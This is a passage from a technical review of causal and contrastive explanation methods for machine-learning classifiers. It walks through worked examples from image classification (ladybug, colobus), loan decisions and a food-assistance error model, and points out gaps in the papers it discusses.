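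This part of the theory relies on Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of explanation, which Halpern later replaced. In *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023), McAreavey and Liu show that Miller's version inherits its faults. In their example, a forest burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where benzine has been spilled. The person asking knows that lightning struck and that any match would have landed on benzine, but not whether anyone dropped one. Miller's definition allows "nobody dropped a match" as an explanation of why there was a fire rather than no fire, even though dropping one would not have prevented the fire.

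The older definition creates this problem because it accepts causes with unnecessary parts, so "lightning and no match" counts as a cause of the fire. It also requires an explanation to tell the person asking something she doesn't know. She knows about the lightning, but not that there was no match.

McAreavey and Liu offer two replacements, one built on Halpern's later definition and the other on a proposal by the philosopher Borner. Neither counts the missing match as an explanation. McAreavey and Liu also prove that all three versions have the same structure. In each, we take part of an explanation of the fact and part of an explanation of the foil, and keep as many variables as possible that differ between them. A contrastive explanation can therefore be no better than the ordinary definition of explanation it is built on. Both replacements still require each difference to help explain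 the fact, so they too would leave out the size of the pelican.

### When nobody names the foil

People seldom say what their foil is. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, recall the bank robber Willie Sutton, who reportedly said that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was why he robbed at all.

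They tested how people work out the foil by giving 200 participants 15 short stories. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. One group chose what the question meant from three options. The other groups were not asked about the question, and chose what could happen next, what was closest to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. So the foil tends to be whatever seems, in hindsight, to have been the likely alternative. A tool that makes the easiest assumption, that the foil is the label the network ranked second, may therefore choose the wrong foil.

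Four language models did the same task. Llama-3.1-70B's most common answer matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two much smaller models matched in only 6 and 5, and guessing would match in about 5. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and newer models might do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened.

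*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) handles an unstated foil differently. It concerns programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. When the question has no explicit foil, the method answers it for every valid foil and combines the answers. This is safe, but it can undo the benefit of a contrast. For the spider, it would bring back all five features, because the foil "bee" alone requires all of them.

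### Foils for neural networks

Miller's definition also needs an agreed causal model. The toy program has variables for legs and wings, but a network that labels photographs has only pixels and unnamed internal values. The toy program also has only one combination of features for "beetle", while countless photographs show beetles. CC3 requires only that some possible situation produce the foil, and that situation need not be close to the original picture. Wachter and colleagues' search looks for close inputs, but for photographs it can end in an adversarial image.

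Recent work on neural networks has adopted foils more readily than pairs of causes. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* defines the causes of a single outcome, although one could introduce a foil by defining the outcome as "not beetle". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies mistakes by language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It pairs the wrong token with one that would have led to a better continuation. The researchers choose the highest-ranked suitable token from the model's ten most likely. If there is none, they look at the top ten of a stronger related model, and failing that, they choose a token by hand. These are pairs of outputs, and choosing the foil is partly a matter of judgement.

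*Contrastive Projection* (2026) comes closer to answering a bi-factual question. It runs a language model on two prompts, subtracts one internal state from the other, and translates the difference into the tokens it favours. For "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is", the difference at the last word favours Tokyo, London and Paris in one direction and yen, dollar and yuan in the other. Whatever the two states share cancels out, as shared features do under CC4. But Miller's definition also requires each side of the difference to be a cause of its outcome, and subtraction alone can't show that.

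## A ladybug that becomes a newt: sufficient, necessary and complete pixel sets

An image classifier may still label a photograph of a ladybug "ladybug" when all but one small patch is masked, then switch to "newt" when a few more pixels are uncovered. *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives this example, but puts the number of extra pixels at 10 in one place and at 20 in another. The classifier labels the full photograph "ladybug" again.

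A classifier is monotonic if uncovering more of a picture never removes the original label. The ears-or-tail classifier is monotonic, but the ladybug example shows that real image classifiers are not always monotonic. A pixel set that ReX finds sufficient on a blank background may therefore not be sufficient when slightly more of the picture is visible.

A toy classifier can behave the same way. The photograph consists of the patch $A$, the extra pixels $B$ and the rest of the picture $C$. The classifier labels it "ladybug" whenever $A$ is visible, unless $B$ is also visible and $C$ is masked.

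### Enough, needed, or both

A sufficient explanation starts from the blank picture, the context $u_0$. A necessary explanation starts from the original photograph, the context $u_1$, and is a minimal set of pixels $S$ such that

$$(M, u_1) \models [S \leftarrow 0](O = 0).$$

In words, masking the pixels in $S$ removes the label, but masking any smaller set inside $S$ does not. A set is a complete explanation if its pixels alone give the label on a blank background, masking them in the original image removes the label, and no smaller set inside it passes both tests. The table gives sufficient, necessary and complete sets for four small classifiers.

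| The label appears if these are visible | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ears or tail | ears; tail | ears and tail together | ears and tail together |
| ears and tail | ears and tail together | ears; tail | ears and tail together |
| $A$, or both $B$ and $C$ | $A$; $B$ with $C$ | $A$ with $B$; $A$ with $C$ | $A$ with $B$; $A$ with $C$ |
| ladybug toy: $A$, unless $B$ shows without $C$ | $A$ | $A$; $C$ | $A$ |

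A complete explanation is the same for "ears or tail" as for "ears and tail", so the sufficient and necessary sets are worth keeping as well. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2025) studies the same two properties without causal models, and finds that explanations between sufficiency and necessity can reveal important features that one would otherwise miss.

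In the toy ladybug example, $A$ is sufficient, $C$ is necessary, and they share no pixels. This cannot happen with a monotonic classifier. If a sufficient set and a necessary set were disjoint, masking the whole necessary set would leave the sufficient set visible, so the label would have to be both removed and kept. In the real photograph, the patch and the extra pixels together give "newt", so masking all the other pixels removes the "ladybug" label. Those other pixels therefore contain a necessary set that is disjoint from the patch.

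The toy example also shows that completeness is a weaker condition than it sounds. $A$ is complete, yet the label is lost when $B$ is visible and $C$ is not.

Kelly and Chockler say that sufficient and necessary explanations always exist, because in the worst case the whole picture is one. For necessary explanations, this argument works only if the network gives the blank picture a different label. If a network labels a blank scan "no tumour", masking the whole of a scan with that label does not change the label, and there may be no necessary explanation.

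The definitions so far don't depend on the network's confidence. An explanation is $\delta$-confident if the network's confidence in the masked picture is at least $\delta$ times its confidence in the original. A complete explanation is 1-complete if the two confidences are exactly equal. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, the network MobileNet wrongly labels a photograph "ox" with a confidence of 0.29. The sufficient set also gives "ox", but with a confidence of 0.18, so it is $\delta$-confident only for $\delta$ up to about 0.6.

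### A picture and its inverse

Deciding whether a set of pixels is a necessary or a complete explanation is co-NP-complete, as it is for sufficient explanations, so Kelly and Chockler again approximate. Their algorithm builds two pictures at once:

- It ranks the pixels with ReX and records the network's label and confidence for the original.
- It starts with a blank picture and a copy of the original.
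- It takes the next pixel in the ranking, uncovers it in the blank picture and masks it in the copy. Each picture is therefore always the inverse of the other.
- It stops when the first picture has the original label, with at least $\delta$ times the original confidence, and the copy has a different label.

The pixels moved so far are the approximate complete explanation. The label the network gives the copy without those pixels is the inverse classification.

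For the ears-or-tail classifier, suppose the ranking puts the ears first. Once the algorithm has moved the ears, the classifier labels both pictures "cat", because the copy still shows the tail. The algorithm continues until it has moved enough of the tail as well. For the starfish, it has to damage all four sufficient regions, and ReX's ranking is not designed for that.

The algorithm also checks less than the definition requires. Kelly and Chockler define their target over all partial maskings of the picture, so the set should keep the label whichever other pixels are visible, but the algorithm tests only two pictures at each step. In the toy ladybug example, it would stop at $A$ if $A$ came first, whereas the explanation that holds over all maskings is $A$ together with $C$.

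A second algorithm then makes the explanation 1-complete by adding pixels that bring the confidence back to its original value. Kelly and Chockler call these adjustment pixels and do not count them as part of the complete explanation. If the explanation's confidence is too low, the algorithm adds the most responsible of the remaining pixels. If the confidence is too high, it adds the least responsible ones. It stops when the confidence matches the original to four decimal places.

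Kelly and Chockler describe a 1-complete explanation as essentially equivalent to the whole image for the classifier. That seems too strong, because the algorithm matches only the confidence in the top label, and the scores of the other labels may still differ. The confidence may also pass through the right value several times as pixels accumulate, or jump over it, so where the search stops is partly luck.

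### "Why?" and "why not?"

A separate group of researchers, working in logic, arrived at similar definitions. They translate a classifier into formulas and use a solver to look for counterexamples, so their explanations come with a guarantee over every possible input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, distinguish two kinds:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take.
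- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that we can change, leaving the others as they are, to get a different label.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a classifier with three binary features that returns 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. The paper's example input is (1, 0, 0), and the table adds (1, 1, 1).

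| Input | Label | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | $\{x_2, x_3\}$ | $\{x_2\}$; $\{x_3\}$ |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | $\{x_3\}$; $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | $\{x_1, x_3\}$; $\{x_2, x_3\}$ |

Each family determines the other through its minimal hitting sets. A hitting set of a family shares at least one element with every member. For the input (1, 1, 1), a set that hits both $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ must contain $x_3$ and either $x_1$ or $x_2$, so the minimal hitting sets are the two contrastive explanations, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The minimal sets that hit both of these are $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$, the abductive explanations.

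This holds because fixing a set of features guarantees the label if no change to the remaining features can alter it. That is the case exactly when every set of features that could alter the label includes at least one fixed feature. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues derived the result from Reiter's work on diagnosis, in which conflicts and diagnoses are related in the same way.

This duality gives a method for finding all the explanations of both kinds. For the input (1, 1, 1), it could run as follows:

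- Fix nothing. The label can change, and the smallest change the solver finds is to $x_1$ and $x_3$, so $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is contrastive.
- Fix something that hits this set, say $x_1$. The label can still change, through $x_2$ and $x_3$, so $\{x_2, x_3\}$ is contrastive.
- Fix $x_3$, which hits both. The label can no longer change, so $\{x_3\}$ is abductive.
- Fix $x_1$ and $x_2$, the only other minimal set that hits both. The label cannot change, so $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is abductive, and nothing is left to try.

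In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues ran such a search on classifiers made of many small decision trees, for six tables of data on subjects such as loans and reoffending. It found every explanation for every row. Depending on the table, this took 0.1 to 17 seconds per row on average, and the average row had 2 to 67 contrastive explanations and nearly as many abductive ones. The contrastive explanations were usually smaller, and many consisted of a single feature. When a contrastive explanation has only one feature, that feature must be in every abductive explanation for the same row. More generally, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the features that appear in at least one abductive explanation are the same as those that appear in at least one contrastive explanation.

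### Which picture we start from

Kelly and Chockler prove that abductive explanations are the same as sufficient explanations over all contexts, and that contrastive explanations are the same as actual causes. They also say that contrastive explanations are equivalent to the sufficient explanations found on a blank background, but this is wrong if read as a claim about one photograph. For example, the ears and tail are one joint cause of "cat" in the original photograph but two separate explanations on a blank background.

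The equivalence holds only if the contrastive explanation also starts from the blank picture. The table lists the matches when a pixel can only be masked or uncovered.

| Pixel set | Starting picture | Logical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient on a blank background | blank | contrastive explanation of the missing label |
| Necessary | original | contrastive explanation of the label |
| Sufficient under every partial masking | original, with any of the other pixels masked | abductive explanation of the label |

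The duality connects the last two rows. In the ladybug toy, the only set that is sufficient under every masking is $A$ with $C$, and its minimal hitting sets are $A$ and $C$, the two necessary explanations. The duality also holds for the sets in the first row, which ReX looks for, if the classifier is monotonic. Otherwise, one of these sets can have no pixels in common with a necessary set, as with $A$ and $C$.

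Kelly and Chockler's lemma on how the two kinds of sufficient set are related appears to have its inclusion reversed. As printed, it states that every explanation that is sufficient under all maskings lies inside one that is sufficient on a blank background, but in the same toy example $A$ with $C$ does not lie inside $A$. A set that works under every masking also works when everything else is masked, so it is sufficient on a blank background, and we can shrink it until it is minimal for that test. Each explanation that holds under all maskings therefore *contains* one that holds on a blank background, and may need more pixels.

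Their proof that the version with many contexts is co-NP-complete also seems to have a gap. They show that a set is not minimal by giving a smaller set that works. We can check this quickly if there are only a few contexts, but if the contexts are all the partial maskings, checking means going through exponentially many of them. A valid test combines a co-NP condition (the set always keeps the label) with an NP condition (for each pixel in the set, some masking changes the label once that pixel is dropped). This puts the problem in DP, like actual causation in general.

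Logic-based explanations usually cover all the values a feature can take, not just "visible" and "masked", which matters for images. In 2020 Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree-based classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. In one image of a real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge altered the label. The program that generated the fake digits tends to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. Masking those pixels with black would not have revealed this, because the edges of a real digit's image are already black.

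The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Kelly and Chockler argue that logic-based methods usually need strong assumptions, such as monotonicity or linearity, which image classifiers do not satisfy. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) agree that these methods are hard to scale to current networks, and replace pixels with a few hundred concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They use CLIP, a network trained on images and captions together, to locate each concept in another network's internal values, then erase some concepts and keep others. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the label "ship".

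They too assume monotonicity, here meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original label. Checking whether a set of concepts keeps the label then takes one run of the network, instead of one for every combination of the other concepts. They report evidence that the assumption is reasonable for their networks. It fails for the pixels of the ladybug image, but it may hold better for concepts because each one summarises many pixels.

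### Four per cent and fifty-three per cent

Kelly and Chockler tested their definitions on the convolutional networks ResNet50 and MobileNet and the transformer Swin-T, with pictures from ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD. Each picture took about 6 seconds with either convolutional network and 16 seconds with Swin-T. They also ran their algorithms on rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM to see how much the results depend on ReX's ranking. The table gives the average share of the picture over all three networks and datasets.

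| Ranking | Sufficient | 1-complete |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin-T | 59% |

The most useful result here is the difference between the columns. A twenty-fifth of the picture is enough to recover the label, but recovering the original confidence as well takes about half. Treating a sufficient set as "what the network used" therefore leaves out most of what determined its confidence.

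The figure of 53% needs some care. For the main results Kelly and Chockler set $\delta$ to 1, so the complete explanation already has at least the original confidence before the adjustment begins. The adjustment pixels therefore bring the confidence down, and it is odd to describe them as pixels that the network needs. The three tools also agree closely on 1-completeness, even though their sufficient sets differ greatly. Kelly and Chockler conclude that all three rankings perform well, but this agreement could equally mean that the ranking hardly matters when the confidence has to match to four decimal places. Testing a random ranking would help settle this. The sizes also vary a great deal between pictures, with standard deviations of about 30% of the picture for each tool.

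Of the networks, ResNet50 needs the fewest pixels for both sufficient and complete explanations. MobileNet needs more pixels for the label but very few for the adjustment, so its complete explanations already account for nearly all of its confidence. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.5 makes the complete explanations smaller and the adjustment sets larger.

### What the network returns instead

When the complete explanation is masked, the network must return a different label. ResNet50 labels one photograph "colobus", a kind of monkey, and the complete explanation includes the muzzle. With the complete explanation masked, the label becomes "guenon", another monkey. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network relies on the muzzle to refine its answer. The new label can also be unrelated to the original. When the complete explanation is masked in the photograph that MobileNet mislabelled "ox", the label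 becomes "moped", with a confidence of 0.13. MobileNet labels the adjustment pixels on their own "picket fence".

To measure this, Kelly and Chockler count the steps between the two labels in ImageNet's label hierarchy. The distance is usually not large, with a maximum of 24, and the pattern is similar for all three networks and all the datasets. This suggests that the networks often switch to a related category. But ImageNet has many closely related labels, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so damaging a picture of a dog will often change its label to another breed. Comparing these distances with those between randomly chosen labels would make them easier to interpret.

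The first version of Kelly and Chockler's paper called necessary explanations "contrastive", and the revision replaced that word with "necessary". The new word is better because the person asking a contrastive question normally chooses the alternative. In "colobus rather than guenon, because of the muzzle", the alternative, guenon, depends instead on the photograph and the masking value. All these experiments masked pixels with zero, and another value could lead to another label.

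Ignatiev and colleagues made the same distinction in 2020. A basic contrastive explanation shows how to change the label, and a targeted one shows how to change it to a particular label. The duality with abductive explanations holds only for the basic kind. To find a targeted explanation, they let every feature vary, require the chosen label, and then return the features one by one to their actual values as long as the chosen label remains possible. This works if the features can take any value. With masking alone, there may be no way to cover parts of a colobus image so that the network returns "gorilla".

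Even a basic contrastive explanation shows only that changing its features can change the label. In the three-feature classifier, changing $x_2$ to 1 turns the label of (1, 0, 0) into 1, but only because $x_1$ is also 1. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva therefore list what has to stay the same along with what has to change. They find the changed input, here (1, 1, 0), and compute an abductive explanation of its new label, here $x_1$ and $x_2$. In this explanation, $x_2$ is the change and $x_1$ is its support. When both are 1, the label is 1 whatever the value of $x_3$. Ignatiev and his colleagues computed such explanations for tree ensembles and neural networks.

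The same step would improve the explanation of the monkey. After masking the muzzle, one could run ReX again on the masked picture to find which of the remaining pixels are enough for "guenon". If they lie on the animal's face or fur, the contrast is probably about monkeys, but if they lie along the edge of the masked area, it is about the mask.

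## A loan applicant whose features depend on one another: exact causes

All the pixel sets so far depend on the assumption that the inputs do not affect one another, so masking one pixel leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of images, but it is plainly false of most records about people.

Chockler and colleagues think the pixels of an image are causally independent. They point out that even a real object in front of the subject leaves the uncovered pixels unchanged. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated because photographs show real things, but Chockler and colleagues do not count this correlation as a causal connection.

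Two years earlier, Chockler and Halpern had written that the independence assumption is generally untrue in practice, and that they adopted it because it makes explanations much easier to extract. Their example of why it is untrue was that if some pixels show a cat's ear, the pixels below them should show an eye. But they define inputs as independent when setting some of them has no effect on the others, so this is a weak counterexample. The ear and the eye appear together because there was a cat in front of the camera, and painting over the ear doesn't change the eye.

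Their example of two coupled pixels does break the assumption. Each pixel has its own power supply, but when the first pixel is on, it turns the second off, even if the second has power. The classifier returns "active" if either pixel is on. The equations are the same as in the example of two rocks thrown at a bottle, with power in place of throws. Suppose both pixels have power, so the first is on and the second is off. Cutting the first pixel's power turns on the second, and the label stays "active", so the first pixel's power is not a but-for cause of the label. It is an actual cause, because we may hold the second pixel off, as it actually was, and cutting the first pixel's power then changes the label.

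Masking the first pixel, by contrast, edits the image and leaves the second pixel off. The label disappears, so a tool that ignores the coupling still returns the right pixel. Leaving every other input as it was is one of the contingencies that the 2015 definition allows. The example shows that but-for causation is not enough when pixels are coupled, but it does not show that ignoring the coupling produces a false cause.

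### Income, savings and a safety deposit box

Dependence matters more to someone who wants to know what to do next. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a bank that grants a loan if

$$\text{income} + 5 \times \text{savings} > 225{,}000.$$

An applicant's savings are 30% of her income plus an initial deposit, and customers with savings above 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a model trained on past applications could correctly predict "loan" from the box alone. But advising an applicant to rent a box to get a loan would be absurd. Savings of 45,001 would get her the loan, whatever her income.

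Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, of which 2,500 is the deposit. How much would she have had to earn for the bank to approve her?

| What stays fixed as her income rises | Income needed | Savings at that income |
|---|---|---|
| Her savings | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Only her deposit | 85,000 | 28,000 |

Wachter and colleagues' method gives an income of 100,000 because it keeps every other feature as it was. If the applicant's savings grow with her income, 85,000 is enough. (Both incomes bring her exactly to 225,000, so strictly she needs slightly more.) The 2015 definition of actual cause allows both answers because it lets us choose which variables to hold at their actual values.

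But if she hears only that she needs to earn 85,000, she may conclude that her savings no longer matter and spend some of them. Beckers therefore adds a list of variables that nobody should interfere with. These variables are not held fixed, because her savings have to be free to grow with her income. The full explanation is that the bank refused her because her income was 75,000 rather than 85,000, given her deposit of 2,500 and provided that nobody interferes with her savings.

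Guarantees need the same addition. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan with 25,000 to spare. If the bank tells him only that his income and deposit are enough, and he then spends 20,000 of his savings, it will refuse him.

Beckers proves that these distinctions disappear when no input affects another, since holding a variable fixed is then the same as leaving it alone. His three notions of sufficient explanation become equivalent, as do his three notions of counterfactual dependence. He concludes that methods that assume independence are extremely limited as guides to action, but accepts that keeping everything else fixed is appropriate for explaining the model's own behaviour.

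Dependence also matters when we judge a past decision. In another of Beckers's examples, Billy rejects religious job applicants, Cindy rejects applicants who are not religious, and the company hires only people whom neither rejects. A religious applicant is rejected, but she would also have been rejected if she had not been religious. A fairness test that checks only whether the result would have been different therefore detects no unfairness. Beckers proposes testing for actual causes instead. Under his own definition, her religion caused the rejection through Billy. The 2015 definition gives the same result, because we can hold fixed that Cindy did not reject her.

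The two definitions disagree when an applicant's features are more than enough for the outcome. For example, an applicant with an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000 will have savings of 125,000. The bank would have approved him whatever his income, so under the 2015 definition his income is only part of a joint cause. Beckers counts his income of 250,000, rather than 200,000, as a cause by itself, because 250,000 is enough for approval without any savings and 200,000 is not. Knowing this would be useful to him if he were thinking of taking a lower-paid job and spending his savings.

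Beckers assumes that we know the causal model perfectly, and he does not offer a method for computing any of these explanations.

### Five linked features

Jannick Strobel, Muqsit Azeem and Stefan Leue attach a causal model of the inputs to a neural network and compute every actual cause of its output in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. In their example, a network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default, and the bank treats a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. The network has five yes-or-no inputs: high income ($X_1$), negative cashflow ($X_2$), high expenses ($X_3$), unsecured exposure ($X_4$) and a guarantor ($X_5$). The equations are

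$$X_1 = U_1, \quad X_5 = U_5, \quad X_3 = U_3 \oplus X_1,$$
$$X_2 = U_2 \oplus (\neg X_1 \land X_3), \quad X_4 = U_4 \oplus (\neg X_5 \land X_2).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ is XOR, so a background variable with the value 1 flips the result of the rule that follows it. Without these flips, high income leads to high expenses, high expenses without high income lead to negative cashflow, and negative cashflow without a guarantor leads to unsecured exposure.

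The applicant has high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Two rules are reversed for her, because her high income should have prevented the negative cashflow, and the negative cashflow should have led to unsecured exposure. The network gives her a score of 0.66, so the bank classifies her as high risk. The table shows what happens when we change one feature.

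| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | high (0.66) |
| Expenses no longer high | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | low (0.41) |
| Cashflow no longer negative | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | high |
| Cashflow no longer negative, $X_4$ held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | low |
| Income no longer high | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | high |

Her high expenses are a cause without any contingency. Lowering them makes the risk low and leaves her other features unchanged, since in this model expenses affect cashflow only when income is not high. Her negative cashflow is a cause only under a contingency. If we remove it, unsecured exposure appears and keeps the risk high, just as Billy's rock breaks the bottle when Suzy does not throw. If we remove it and hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, the risk becomes low. There are no other minimal causes.

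Repairing the applicant's cashflow oddly creates unsecured exposure, because the background variable $U_4$ reverses the rule in every situation, not only the one that occurred. A more natural reading is that an unmodelled factor protected her from exposure, in which case she would remain protected after her cashflow improved. The example illustrates the definition correctly, but its preemption comes from the choice of XOR.

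Strobel and colleagues say that the two causes are more informative than the minimal sufficient set, $\{X_2, X_3\}$. But the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations implies that changing either feature, with everything else fixed, lowers the risk. A method that ignored the dependence between features would return the same two causes for this applicant. The causal model also shows that changing her cashflow lowers the risk only if her unsecured exposure stays as it was.

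Another applicant has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither high income nor negative cashflow. The network again returns high risk, and ignoring the dependence gives different causes.

| Features treated as | Minimal causes |
|---|---|
| Linked by the equations | income alone; expenses with exposure (cashflow held fixed) |
| Independent | income with expenses; income with exposure; expenses with exposure |

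In the linked model, raising his income also lowers his expenses, because the usual rule is reversed for him too. Together the two changes make him low risk, so income is a cause by itself. If the features are independent, raising his income leaves his expenses high, and he stays high risk unless something else also changes.

The right list depends on the question. Two inputs must change to change the network's decision, so the list for independent features describes the network accurately. The list for linked features describes the network and the applicant's circumstances together, and he would need it to decide what to do.

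### Ruling out many contingencies at once

When we test a possible cause, each feature has one of three roles: we change it, hold it at its actual value, or let it follow its equation. Five features allow $3^5 = 243$ assignments of roles, 211 of which change at least one feature. With 28 features there are about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$. Strobel and colleagues avoid testing them one at a time by borrowing a technique from network verification, where one proves that a network's output stays within certain limits for a whole range of inputs:

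- Take the smallest candidate sets first, and skip any set that contains a cause already found. Switch the features in the candidate set to their opposite values.
- Mark every other feature as undecided, meaning that we may either hold it or let it follow its equation.
- Work out the range of values that each feature could take, and from those the range of possible scores.
- If the whole range is at or above 0.5, no contingency in this group changes the label, so discard the group. If the whole range is below 0.5, the candidate set is a cause.
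- If the range includes scores on both sides of 0.5, choose an undecided feature and split the group in two, holding the feature in one half and letting it follow its equation in the other. Repeat the calculation for each half.

To pass ranges through the causal model, the method replaces logic with arithmetic, so "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a + b - ab$. These formulas match the logic when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, and also give sensible limits when a value is uncertain. In the network, the method calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each weighted sum, layer by layer.

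Changing the income of the woman in the first table gives a range of 0.08 to 1.00, which is inconclusive. After splitting on cashflow and then on expenses, all four groups lie at or above 0.5, so income is not a cause. Adding a guarantor gives 0.35 to 0.83, and one split on unsecured exposure rules it out as a cause. Changing cashflow and splitting on unsecured exposure gives one group that stays high risk and one that becomes low risk.

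The method finds every minimal cause because a calculated range may be too wide but never too narrow. It therefore never discards a group that contains a working contingency, and a range that is too wide only leads to more splitting. It tests small sets first, which ensures that the causes are minimal. In the worst case, it examines about twice as many groups as there are assignments, and each group takes more computation than a single run of the network, so the method saves time only if it can discard most groups early.

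The search continues past the first contingency it finds until it reaches the smallest one, whose size determines the degree of responsibility. Strobel and colleagues define this degree as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of variables held fixed. High expenses have degree 1 and negative cashflow 1/2. For the second applicant, their formula gives the pair of expenses and exposure a degree of 1/2. The later formula that Alechina and colleagues used would give 1/3, because it also counts the features inside the cause.

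### Up to 28 variables

Strobel and colleagues compared their algorithm with three alternatives. One was brute force, using the same minimality shortcut and fast hardware as their algorithm. Another was an integer program that Ibrahim and Pretschner proposed in 2020, which expresses the definition as linear constraints on whole numbers that a general solver then solves.

The third alternative is beam search, which Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) use in *Searching for Actual Causes*. Their method builds sets of changes step by step, keeping at each step only those that a scoring function estimates are closest to removing the outcome. They also prove that splitting the search into smaller problems along the causal graph loses no causes. Unlike the earlier exact solvers, their method handles variables with more than two values and models that involve chance. However, it can miss causes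 or return sets that are not minimal, and the user has to design the scoring function for each problem.

The tests used a network with 480 hidden units and random causal models, with nine runs for each size. A set counted as a cause if changing it moved the network's output by more than 0.3. Each run had a limit of 180 seconds. The table gives median times in seconds.

| Variables | Strobel and colleagues | Brute force | Integer program | Reyd and colleagues |
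|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.2 | none finished | 2.8 |
| 14 | 5.0 | 5.4 | none finished | most ran out of time |
| 20 | 5.8 | 92.0 | none finished | none finished |
| 28 | 34.5 | none finished | none finished | none finished |

The new algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables, two thirds of the runs with 30, and none with 34. Brute force found the same causes in every run that both finished. The comparison with beam search is less conclusive. Beam search's running time grows only polynomially at a fixed precision, so its steep rise here probably depends on how the researchers set the precision.

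The new algorithm's running time stayed almost the same as the network grew from 96 hidden units to 8,160. That test used ten variables, so the network had only 1,024 possible inputs. The result is encouraging for large networks with few input variables, but it doesn't help with a photograph, which has tens of thousands of pixels.

The complete list of causes may also be too long to read. More than two thirds of the completed runs had several minimal causes, and 30% had at least 15. Most of the causes were also large, with only 1.7% having one or two features and about 40% having more than eight. A search that stops at sets of eight features finishes nearly every run with up to 38 variables, but misses the 40% of causes that are larger. These are random models, though, and real records may have simpler causes.

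Another approach gives up exactness for speed. *Differentiable Causal Search* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) replaces the definition's yes-or-no conditions with continuous scores for how nearly each one holds, and replaces interventions with gradual shifts in the variables. This allows a search for causes by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks. On synthetic graphs, the method approximated the true causes to within about 5% and ran at least 60 times faster. Strobel and colleagues suggest using gradients to propose candidate causes and their own algorithm to check them.

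### Spurious causes in a food-assistance programme

To measure the effect of ignoring dependence, Strobel and colleagues deleted all the arrows between features in their random models and reran the search. Across 111 test cases, they found 59% more causes, which were 20% larger on average, but only a third of the true minimal causes were among them. Most of the extra sets change the output in the real model but are not minimal, because a smaller set would also change it once its effects spread to other features.

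They then turned to a real case, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Each year reviewers reinvestigate a small sample of households to find payment errors, and states with persistently high error rates face penalties. The researchers trained a network on the government's 2024 data to predict which households had an error in their original decision, so that reviewers could start with those households.

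The network has 20 yes-or-no inputs. Ten are facts about the household, such as whether it has an elderly member. The other ten follow from these facts under federal regulations. For example, "elderly or disabled" is true if the household has an elderly or disabled member, and such households are exempt from one of the income tests. The causal model therefore comes almost directly from the regulations.

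The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. The new algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds to find all the causes for a profile, compared with 43 seconds for brute force. The integer program ran out of time on 3 profiles, and beam search on 10. The median profile had 23 minimal causes with the causal model and 50 when the researchers treated the 20 inputs as independent. They classified 14.9% of the 1,118 causes found under the independence assumption as spurious.

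The term "spurious" is misleading here. According to an appendix, the researchers changed the features in the set, recomputed the derived features from the regulations, and called the set spurious if the household was still flagged. This test allows no contingency, so Suzy's throw would fail it. Negative cashflow in the paper's own loan example would also fail, because removing it makes unsecured exposure appear and the risk stays high. Yet the paper's algorithm correctly returns negative cashflow as a cause.

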